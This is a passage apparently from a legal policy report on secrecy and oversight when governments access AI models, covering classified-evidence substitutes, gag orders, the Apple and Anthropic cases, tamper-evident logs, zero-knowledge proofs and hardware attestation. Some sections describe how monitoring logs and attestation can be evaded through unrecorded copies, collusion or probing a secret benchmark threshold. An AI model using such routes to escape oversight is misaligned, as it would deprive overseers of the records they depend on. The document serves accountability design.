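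Under the Act, defendants must tell the court before trial which classified information they expect to use. The judge decides whether that information is relevant and admissible, in a closed hearing if the government asks for one. If it is, the government can propose replacing it with a summary or a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. If it doesn't, and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge will keep the information secret but normally dismiss the charges. The judge can instead choose a smaller penalty, such as deciding the disputed point against the government.

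Suppose prosecutors charge an engineer with lying about when an agency learned from a test that an AI model could break into a bank's network. If she needs to prove only the date, the government can admit that the agency knew by 3 May without revealing the agency's methods. If her defence is that the agency ran the test badly, that admission would not help her, and an adequate summary would have to describe how the test worked.

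The Act gives the government a strong reason to write a good summary, because it can lose the case if the summary is bad. In a civil case under *Reynolds*, the other side usually loses when the evidence stays secret. The justices defended this by noting that the government was only a defendant and had agreed to be sued on limited terms. That reasoning fits poorly when the government has ordered a company to shut down a model, because the government acted first and the company is suing to defend itself. Congress could extend the Act's approach to such orders. An agency that could neither disclose a reason nor provide an adequate substitute would then have to drop that reason, much as British ministers must when they refuse to give a gist.

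The "silent witness rule" is a more disputed substitute. The witness, judge, jury and lawyers have the secret document in front of them, but the public does not. The witness refers to its contents by code, for example by testifying that "the person on line 3 met an official from Country B". The Act does not mention this method. In 2007 prosecutors wanted to use it for much of the trial of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two pro-Israel lobbyists accused of passing on defence secrets. Judge T. S. Ellis refused because this would in effect have closed the trial to the public. He later allowed a much narrower version, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

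The accused must be able to see the evidence too. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), jurors received full copies of classified documents, but the defendant had seen only versions with parts blacked out. An appeals court held that this violated his right to confront the evidence, but it upheld his conviction because the other evidence was so strong.

In AI cases, codes would work best for hiding names. If a witness calls a power company "Company A", engineers can still discuss how the model got into its network. Codes are much less useful for hiding a method of attack, because a lawyer can hardly cross-examine someone about why "step 3" defeated "component D" without explaining what those terms mean, and people in the public gallery would learn almost nothing from the exchange.

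### Gag orders and national security letters

The government can bar a company from revealing that it has received an order. The best-known American example is the national security letter, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from phone and internet companies without a judge's approval. It covers information such as names, addresses and billing records, so the FBI could not use one to obtain a model's weights. A senior official can forbid the company to disclose the letter by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company may still talk to its lawyers and to the people it needs to carry out the order.

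Since 2015, a company that wants a judge to review the gag has only had to tell the government, rather than start a lawsuit itself. The government must then apply to a court within 30 days. If the company never objects, no judge reviews the gag. A judge who does review it must keep it in place if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 2017.

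The FBI's rules also require it to reconsider a gag three years after it opens a full investigation and again when it closes the investigation. An FBI official can extend the gag both times. The rules require no further review after that, so the gag can continue indefinitely unless the company goes to court.

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004. The FBI dropped its demand for records two years later but kept the gag. Until 2010 he could not say publicly that he had received the letter, and even then he could not reveal what kinds of records the FBI had requested. These included a customer's web browsing history and online purchases. In 2015 Judge Victor Marrero lifted the rest of the gag, partly because the government had already published much of the same information. By then, the secrecy mainly prevented the public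 from debating how broadly the FBI interpreted its powers.

A gag on an AI developer should end automatically after a short period, perhaps 90 days, unless the government persuades a judge to renew it. The government would then have to keep explaining what harm disclosure would cause, and a forgotten gag would lapse. The gag should never prevent the developer from talking to the witness, because a developer is often the first to notice that an agency has gone beyond what it asked for.

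### Ralls and TikTok

In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them, citing national security. Ralls had presented its case to the committee that reviews foreign investments without seeing the evidence against it, so it had to guess what to answer.

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that it could review the procedure behind the president's decision, even though Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision itself. Because the government was taking away Ralls's property, it had to tell the company what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The two sides settled in 2015 without a ruling on whether the wind farms had been a threat.

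The right to unclassified evidence is a low minimum, because it may give a company almost nothing if an agency puts its whole case in a classified file. Still, a developer could use it to obtain a good deal, including letters between agencies, published test scores and complaints from competitors. The same appeals court would review shutdown orders under Lieu's kill switch bill, so its approach could matter directly for AI. A supplier that has lost only future sales may find it harder to show that the government has taken its property, which is relevant to the Anthropic cases discussed in a later section.

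In TikTok's case, the government did file classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not read. The evidence was part of its defense of an April 2024 law that required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or see it banned in the United States. TikTok wanted the court to disregard the evidence or appoint a special master to examine it. The same District of Columbia court upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did so in January 2025. Both said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered evidence that the other side could not see.

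Outsiders cannot check whether a judge who reads a secret file can then ignore it. It would be safer for the judge to decide first whether the public evidence is enough, and open the secret file only if it is not. That would also discourage an agency from adding classified material just to make a weak case look more serious.

### Apple's challenge in Britain

According to press reports, the British home secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025 that required it to be able to provide users' data in decrypted form. The Washington Post reported the notice on 7 February. Later that month, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. It then challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

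In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Home Office wanted the existence of the case kept secret and objected to any public listing of the hearing. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal called a completely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" and published the date, the case number and the judges' names. It still held the hearing in private, because admitting reporters would have revealed what the government wanted to hide. On 7 April 2025 it refused to conceal the "bare details", meaning the names of the parties and the general subject. The judges said they had to accept the home secretary's view of the harm from disclosure unless it was irrational or legally flawed, so a weak claim can fail even under this very deferential test. Their full reasons are in a private judgment.

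The government could still "neither confirm nor deny" that the notice existed. Defenders of this policy usually argue that it works only if officials apply it every time. If they deny some orders, their silence about others becomes an admission, and criminals can work out which services to avoid. Privacy International and Liberty, two campaign groups that had brought their own case, wanted the tribunal to examine the policy. In July 2025 the tribunal declined because this would delay Apple's case, as Computer Weekly reported in *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025). It planned a public hearing on "assumed facts" instead.

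Lawyers can argue a case on assumed facts, using a hypothetical notice so that nobody has to confirm the real one. This can work for a pure question of law, such as whether the Act allows a notice to cover users abroad. It works less well for deciding whether a notice is proportionate, because that depends on what the notice demands and how many people it affects.

The main hearing slipped from early 2026 to December and then to 2027. Meanwhile, politicians and officials kept talking about the dispute. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, and in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order. Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), two members of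 Congress told it that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but not Congress.

The tribunal held a further hearing on 17 September 2026 in three parts: one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without the campaign groups or Apple. A lawyer instructed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) reports the home secretary's evidence that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice. But The Times had cited "Home Office sources" as confirming it. The Home Office replied, without giving details, that it had investigated and found no government source. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any damage.

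The last omission is significant because officials had predicted in 2025 that naming Apple would harm national security. The tribunal named Apple anyway, and the government then had 17 months to record what happened, which is a more direct test of predicted harm than judges usually get.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, ruling that the government had not shown that doing so would damage national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judges' observation that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful or whether the public may learn what it requires. The confirmation came 21 months after the first press report, and a frontier model could be obsolete by the end of a dispute that long.

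The legal test affects the result. In February 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, had let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held information about the same notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The ICO applied an exemption for information about security bodies, which does not require the government to prove harm. An AI law that exempted everything "relating to" an intelligence agency would also skip the first of the five steps.

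The US Supreme Court has been more willing to protect a widely reported secret. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), it let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. The justices accepted that confirmation from CIA insiders could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. Official silence can therefore still serve a purpose after the news has reported a secret. The judge has to ask what confirmation would add to what hostile governments and criminals already believe.

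### A classified AI benchmark

The same steps apply to the classified benchmark used to decide which models the June 2026 order covers. The benchmark includes test questions, software flaws, scores and administrative rules, and each would cause different harm if disclosed, so a claim that the whole benchmark must stay secret is too broad. The table shows one way an agency could separate them.

| Information | Suggested treatment | Harm if published | Substitute or end date |
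|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | Secret | Criminals could use it before users install a fix | Tell the software's maker; reconsider after the fix |
| Test questions | Secret while in use | Developers could train models on them, and scores would mean less | Describe the kinds of task; publish retired questions that are safe |
| Exact pass mark | Secret if the agency shows harm | Developers could aim just below it | Publish categories of ability; review every year |
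| Existence of the threshold, and its legal basis | Public | None apparent, since both are in the published order | None needed |
| Deadlines and appeal route | Public | Very little | None needed |
| Number of reviews and outcomes | Public once a year | Could identify a company if there are few reviews | Delay the figures, or combine two years |
| Result for one model | Tell the developer at once, and the public if the government restricts the model | Could draw thieves to the model | Gist for the developer; short delay before public notice |

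De Mooy draws a similar line and also proposes rules for the decision. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of decisions, such as release, conditional release or a time-limited delay, with written reasons based on published standards. The government would have to identify its legal authority for restricting a model after the deadline. If the reviewing body failed to report as required, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

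A fixed set of decisions helps because an official can choose "delay" without revealing which test the model failed. De Mooy's call for prompt public notice of every restriction is more debatable, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also tells thieves which weights are worth stealing. Delaying the notice for a few days while the company improves its security would be reasonable, but delaying it for months would hide the fact that the government had used its power.

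### Fragments that add up

The best argument for broader secrecy is that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. In *Herring*, the Third Circuit quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion saying that "bits and pieces" of data may help a foreign intelligence service even when each piece looks unimportant. The agency may also know which other pieces the adversary has, while the judge sees only the piece in dispute.

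Courts have accepted claims that even simple numbers must stay secret. American companies may publish the number of surveillance demands they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures, but a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023). The court accepted that exact figures could show adversaries which services the government was watching and when its surveillance had changed.

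Something similar could happen with the AI benchmark. Suppose the government announces that a model scoring 55 on a public hacking test is covered and one scoring 40 is not. An outsider can then guess that the secret line corresponds to a public score between 40 and 55. If a third model scores 47 and is covered, the range narrows to between 40 and 47. Each announcement improves the estimate without revealing the exact line.

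A judge with a clearance can test this argument without guessing what a spy might find interesting. The agency should first show the whole chain of reasoning, including the other fragments, what someone could conclude from them, and what an adversary would then do. An independent expert could then try to work out the secret from the information adversaries probably have. The agency can add material it believes foreign spies have stolen, so that the expert knows at least as much as the spies do. The expert would then try again with the disputed fragment added. If the second attempt is no better than the first, the fragment is probably safe to release.

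AI models can search large amounts of public material for combinations that reveal a secret, which makes the agency's argument stronger than it was in 1953. They also make the experiment cheaper, provided the court runs it on a secure machine. A failed attempt shows only that this expert and this model did not find the connection, so the judge should require a wider margin of safety when a life depends on the secret.

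The judge should also check whether withholding the fragment would protect the secret. Under the June order, developers can ask whether a model is covered. If a developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and each answer halved the range where the threshold might lie, seven answers would locate it to within one point on a 100-point scale. The agency would then protect the secret better by limiting repeated requests than by hiding its annual totals.

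Facts released in different cases can also reveal a secret when combined, and a judge who hears only one case won't notice. One small group of judges should therefore handle all disputes over AI secrets and keep a classified list of what they have released. An agency could use the list to show that one more disclosure would reveal a secret, and a company could use it to show that the government had already disclosed the same kind of fact about a competitor.

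## Witnesses and records while access takes place

An approver who lets an agency use a model for 14 days with one refusal removed will not watch the analysts the whole time. If someone connects the model to the internet on the second day, which the application did not mention, the approver will find out only if another person notices or a machine records it. A log can include every request, even when there are thousands an hour and a person can't read them all. But the log is useless if nobody looks at it, and a person can also ask the analyst for a reason.

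### Who could be present

The table compares four possible witnesses. It describes the roles in general, and a particular person could do better or worse.

| Witness | Independence | Skill | Clearance | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared staff | Low: the agency is their employer's customer | Highest: they know this model | Already have one | Depends on the contract |
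| Court-appointed expert | High, if the court chooses and pays | Depends on the court's list | Needs one from the government | The court can grant it |
| Outside evaluator | Medium: may need the developer's goodwill for future work | High, especially in testing | Often lacks one | None without a contract or law |
| Inspector from another agency | Medium: serves the same government | Usually better at audits than at AI | Usually has one | Usually can only report |

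The developer's engineers would be the first to notice that a model was behaving differently from the version they released, but they would also find it hardest to complain, because their company could lose the government as a customer. An inspector from another agency doesn't have that concern, but may hesitate to embarrass the government, which is also their employer.

A court-appointed expert is the best witness for the most intrusive kinds of access. The expert would answer to the court, as the English supervising solicitor does, but should not take a fee from the side that wants access. Suitable people are scarce, so the court should keep a list of cleared experts. One of the developer's engineers should also attend to run the system and explain what the expert is seeing.

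The expert should be able to pause anything outside the approval, such as the use of an unlisted tool or an attempt to copy files, until the approver decides whether to allow it. During approved work, the expert should only watch and report. Otherwise, an expert who disliked the operation could stop the analysts' approved work while a hospital was under attack.

### OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon

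The best-known example of developer staff in this position comes from a February 2026 agreement that lets the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use OpenAI's models in classified systems. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, and the company keeps control of the filters and other protections. Engineers with security clearances help the government, and safety researchers with clearances are "in the loop".

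That phrase could mean that a researcher sees requests as they arrive or reads a summary once a month. Even if these employees see a great deal, they are not independent witnesses. The published terms do not give them the power to halt a task, and name nobody outside the company and the Pentagon to whom they could report a concern.

The company's control of the filters probably matters more than its staff's presence, because a filter can block a forbidden request automatically, while an engineer who sees one has to persuade someone to stop. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke it. Ending the contract would punish a serious breach, but it is poorly suited to a single improper search, because it would also cut off everyone using the service properly and the company would lose an important customer.

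The contract's wording also makes misuse hard to recognise. A clause added in March says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. An engineer who sees an analyst search for 200 names may not know which of them belong to Americans, or whether the analyst knew. If analysts had to record their purpose before searching, a reviewer could later compare that purpose with the names.

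The agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. It therefore gives OpenAI's cleared staff no role when the NSA previews new models.

### Companies as a check on secret power

Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argues that technology companies, local governments and foreign allies can check secret government action on the public's behalf. Congressional committees often lack the motive and expertise to do so, courts tend to defer to officials, and leakers may expose real secrets. A company that already knows the secret can object without revealing it.

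Companies may also have their own evidence. In 2010 Google discovered Chinese intrusions into a range of American companies and told the government (Deeks, 2020, *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?*). A company with such evidence can tell when an official's account is wrong. It also has a commercial reason to speak up, because it needs accurate warnings to protect its customers.

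Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about surveillance in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). Agencies rely on companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook for data, and these companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist. They can insist on the correct legal procedure for every request and fight in court, as Yahoo did.

An AI developer has similar leverage while an agency uses a model on the developer's servers. It can notice a new kind of request, ask the agency for its legal authority and refuse to proceed without it. But Deeks notes that companies can check the government only while it needs their cooperation, a need that may end once an agency has the model's weights.

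The developer also has less reason to object here than Google had. Deeks expects companies to object mainly when a security threat would hurt them if the government handled it badly. A developer suffers no such harm when an agency uses its model to read a stranger's messages, unless the public finds out.

According to scholars cited in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, companies cooperate because they want to obey the law, help against real threats, please regulators and sell their services. These scholars also think that a government can control a few large companies more easily than many small ones, which is worrying for AI because there are so few frontier developers. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests, found that companies preferred cooperating to paying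 legal costs. He also found that agencies often avoided appealing a refusal for fear of an unfavourable precedent. As a result, judges like him had almost no guidance from higher courts.

Competition further weakens a developer's position. A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected. That is only the government's version of the negotiations, but it shows how an agency can turn to another developer when one refuses. A company's resistance protects the public much less if a competitor will do the work instead.

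*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls regulation through such contracts flexible but "profoundly inadequate". Rozenshtein seems to agree. In February, *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) criticised the "ad hoc haggling" between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A law could give every developer the same duty to keep a log and report misuse, so the Pentagon would gain nothing by choosing the most obliging supplier.

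### Lavabit's key

The case of Lavabit, a small Texas email company with about 400,000 users, shows what a company loses when it has to hand over a copy. In the summer of 2013, the FBI obtained an order to collect information about one customer's messages, such as whom he wrote to, but not the contents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not want to undermine the encryption he had promised his customers. The government then demanded the private keys that protected the connections between Lavabit and all its users.

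Levison offered to collect the one customer's data himself, for a fee, and pass it on. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time. They told the court that software would filter out everyone else's information. Levison first handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable electronic copy. He gave in after two days and closed the company. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the ruling against him, mainly because he had not properly raised his arguments in the lower court.

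The key would have worked just as well on other customers' accounts, though the government may well have intended to look at only one. If Levison had collected the data, an independent expert could have watched one computer and checked that only one customer's information left it. Once the FBI had the key, the expert would have had to watch every computer on which an agent might use it on intercepted traffic.

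Lavabit could have replaced a compromised key to protect later connections, but a developer has no similar remedy once its weights have been copied. With supervised use on the company's servers, there is only one place to watch and one account to close. But as Levison's offer shows, an agency that depends on the company's staff may get its results later than it needs them. An AI developer should therefore keep the weights but be required to provide access within a fixed time.

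### What the log should record

The log should follow the terms of the approved application, so that an inspector can compare what the agency did with what it was allowed to do. The table continues the invented case of the malicious program in hospital networks.

| Field | Example entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version released on 3 March, with the fingerprint of its files | Company's release records |
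| Authority | Approval number 12, valid for 14 days | Approver's own copy |
| User | Analyst 4, signed in with a personal security key | Agency's staff and building records |
| Restrictions changed | Refusal to analyse attack code off at 09:10, on again at 17:30 | Company's settings |
| Tools connected | A program for running code; no internet access | Network settings |
| Copies made | None | Record of data leaving the system |
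| Deletion | 212 outputs deleted on day 15, in an inspector's presence | Inspector's search of the machines |

"Tools connected" needs its own line because tools change what a model can do. Without them, a model can only explain how an attack works, but if an analyst lets it run code and use the internet, it may be able to carry out the attack.

The user field in the log should name one person. If eight analysts shared an account called "cyber unit", each could blame the others for what was done with it. If no copies were made, the "copies made" field should be marked "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody filled it in.

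The log's authority field needs a date as well as a number, so that a reviewer reading it years later knows which version of the rules applied. OpenAI, for example, says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, and that later changes to those rules will not loosen the contract's limits.

The log also has to cover the requests and answers, which may be highly classified. The agency can keep the full text on a secure machine, while the company's log holds only a cryptographic fingerprint of each request and answer. If an inspector later asks for request 1,204, the agency must produce a text that matches the fingerprint. The company doesn't have to learn what the analysts asked, and the inspector can detect whether the agency has replaced an embarrassing request with a harmless one.

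### Fingerprints that reveal changes

Anyone who controls an ordinary log can edit it. To make edits visible, each new entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it. If H is the function that calculates fingerprints, the fingerprint of entry i is

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).

A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the number of requests in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 0. For entry 3, the previous fingerprint is 19 and the analysts sent 300 requests, so the sum is 10 × 19 + 300 = 490, which leaves a remainder of 5. Later, someone changes the 300 to 100.

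| Entry | Original requests | Original fingerprint | Altered requests | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 80 | 19 | 80 | 19 |
| 3 | 300 | 5 | 100 | 96 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 36 | 200 | 18 |

The change alters fingerprints 3, 4 and 5, although entries 4 and 5 are untouched. If a court received the fifth fingerprint, 36, on the day of the fifth entry, it will know that a log whose fifth fingerprint is 18 has a different history.

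The toy function is easy to cheat, because someone could also change entry 5 from 200 requests to 218, which would make the last fingerprint 36 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. Nobody has found two different records with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so this trick would not work in practice.

Someone outside the agency, such as the court, the developer or a newspaper, must hold the last fingerprint, because the function is public and anyone can recalculate the chain. An agency that kept the only copy could change entry 3, calculate new fingerprints for the last three entries and present a consistent log. With a copy held outside, the new fingerprint would not match the original, and the holder could detect the change without having seen any of the entries.

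If a record contains only the number of requests, an outsider can work out that number by calculating the fingerprint of each likely value until one matches the published fingerprint. Frankle and colleagues prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before calculating its fingerprint. The agency should also publish on a fixed schedule, even on days when nothing happens, because a sudden burst of fingerprints could reveal that an operation had begun.

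The agency should publish fingerprints of the log frequently. If it publishes one only every evening, an official can still rewrite the afternoon's entries before then. The chain also can't restore lost entries, so a neutral custodian should keep an encrypted copy of the log in case the agency loses or destroys its own.

### Proving facts about secret orders

Fingerprints show that a record has not changed, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the agency followed the rules. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), MIT computer scientists Goldwasser and Park propose a way to check this without opening the records. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could prove that a secret record complied with a secret rule. Their design also prevents officials from backdating records and makes them account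 for deletions.

Proof that an agency obeyed a secret rule is not very reassuring if the rule lets it copy any model it likes. An independent judge with a security clearance should therefore approve the rule, and the public could then check the proofs that the agency followed it.

Goldwasser and Park also worked on the 2018 design, which adds a role for companies and includes working software. It covers court orders for customer data under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a law for ordinary criminal investigations. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, concerning 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal such orders, and Judge Smith found that many "temporary" seals became permanent because the courts forgot about them.

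When a judge signs an order in this system, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public list that nobody can edit. A commitment is like a sealed envelope whose contents outsiders can't read and the judge can't later change. The judge also posts the date when the court's seal on the order expires, so the public knows when to ask for the order. The agency then posts a commitment to its request, together with a proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over.

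A Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested in 2016 for forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. Under the new system, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge.

The courts could also publish totals without disclosing each judge's figures. Suppose one judge has signed 7 orders and another 4. The first splits 7 into 20, −5 and −8 and sends one number to each of three higher courts. The second does the same with 4, splitting it into −3, 10 and −3. Each higher court adds the two numbers it received. The results are 17, 5 and −11, which add up to 11, and none of the higher courts learns how many orders either judge signed. The actual design uses the twelve regional federal appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of these courts is honest.

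Frankle and colleagues tested the software on a single computer with random data. The twelve-court method added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, not counting the time to send them in. The simpler method, in which all judges take part equally, took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data, could take tens of minutes for large groups, which is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

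The proofs were quick to check, and each was only 287 bytes, about the length of two or three sentences. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. An agency could also prove that its request matched one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which one, and checking that proof took about a third of a second.

These results show that the mathematics is fast enough for the American courts, but not that judges would use the system correctly or that agencies would accept it. The tested proofs also establish only simple facts, mainly that two secret texts are the same. For example, they can show that the email address in a request is the one the judge approved, but they can't show that the judge had good reason to approve it.

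Much of an AI log may require proofs of only simple facts. A company could prove that the model it supplied had the same fingerprint as the model in the order. With more work, an agency could prove that it had stayed below 5,000 requests without publishing the number. The court should have several independent institutions generate the secret random numbers used to set up the proof system, rather than let the agency do it alone, because anyone who keeps those numbers can create convincing proofs of false statements.

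### Hardware that identifies the model

A log entry recording which version of an AI system was running is only as reliable as the person who typed it. Some processors can provide better evidence through remote attestation. The processor runs the software in a protected area, calculates a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that this evidence depends partly on trust in the manufacturer.

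*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer loads its model into the protected area, the tester loads the test, and the hardware signs a report linking the result to that model and test. The NSA could use this to run its classified cyber benchmark without receiving the weights or showing the developer the questions. The same method can later show users that an answer came from the model that passed the test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that a safety filter ran, which would support the log's entry on restrictions.

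Basic attestation only identifies the software on a machine. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that this check guarantees nothing about what the machine computes afterwards. A stronger form also proves that a particular program ran to the end on a given input and produced a given output.

In a small experiment, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tied a record of an outcome to the state of the machine, so that substituting another outcome would invalidate the signature. The experiment used an invented record and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint, so it tested the signing method rather than a working AI system. A witness can't check an answer just by asking the model again, because most models choose their words partly at random.

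Researchers disagree about how soon this will work for large models. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), running them entirely inside protected hardware is impractical because it takes too much memory and slows them down. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement within two or three years. Google and Amazon already rent out suitable machines, though neither offers this protection through its main services for AI models. Slower answers may be acceptable for a few sensitive government operations, even if running models this way for millions of ordinary customers would be too expensive.

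Who controls the machines matters more. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. An intelligence agency that runs a model in its own building might have that control, and it may also have the skill to tamper with the processor. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list resistance to attacks by states among the unsolved problems. The witness should therefore choose or inspect the machines before the agency loads the model, and seal them afterwards.

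### What no log can show

Even a perfect chain of fingerprints can't reveal an act that nobody recorded. If an analyst photographs the screen, or an engineer opens a second account that isn't logged, every fingerprint will still match. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure that a log corresponds to real events.

Separate logs help when the people who keep them have different interests. If the agency records 400 requests and the company records 650, an inspector can investigate the difference. But if the two collude, they can leave the same requests out of both logs. Frankle and colleagues rely on a judge to notice missing records when prosecutors present the data at trial, but much intelligence is never used in court.

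An inspector can look for traces that nobody created for oversight, such as electricity use, computing bills and the amount of data leaving the building. A bill for 650 requests' worth of computing would show that the reported total of 400 was false. But a small job may go unnoticed among thousands of others in a busy data centre.

The hardware in the monitored room can prove which model ran there, but it can't rule out a copy running in another building. Whoever approves a transfer of weights should therefore first assume that some later use may go unseen, and ask whether the agency's reasons are strong enough to justify the transfer despite that risk.

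## How two courts reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026 partly because officials believed the company could alter or switch off its Claude models after the military installed them. An inspector with access to the machines could have checked beforehand whether this was true. Instead, Anthropic had to sue, and the government dropped that claim within a month. Two federal courts reviewed the exclusion under different statutes and drew opposite conclusions from some of the same facts.

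### From contract terms to a security label

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

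In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

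On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company and that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial dealings.

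Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, the first business day after the announcements. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 4 March Anthropic received two notices, each citing a different statute. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products.

### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress wrote the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines the risk similarly, but says "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal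 on Regulation*, describes the second statute as rarely used.

Judge Lin ruled on the first statute on 27 August. She read it as aimed at hidden acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the second statute on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports, but thought they made no difference under this law. He also saw no conflict with Lin's ruling, because the first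 statute refers to an "adversary", which suggests hostility, while this one refers to "any person".

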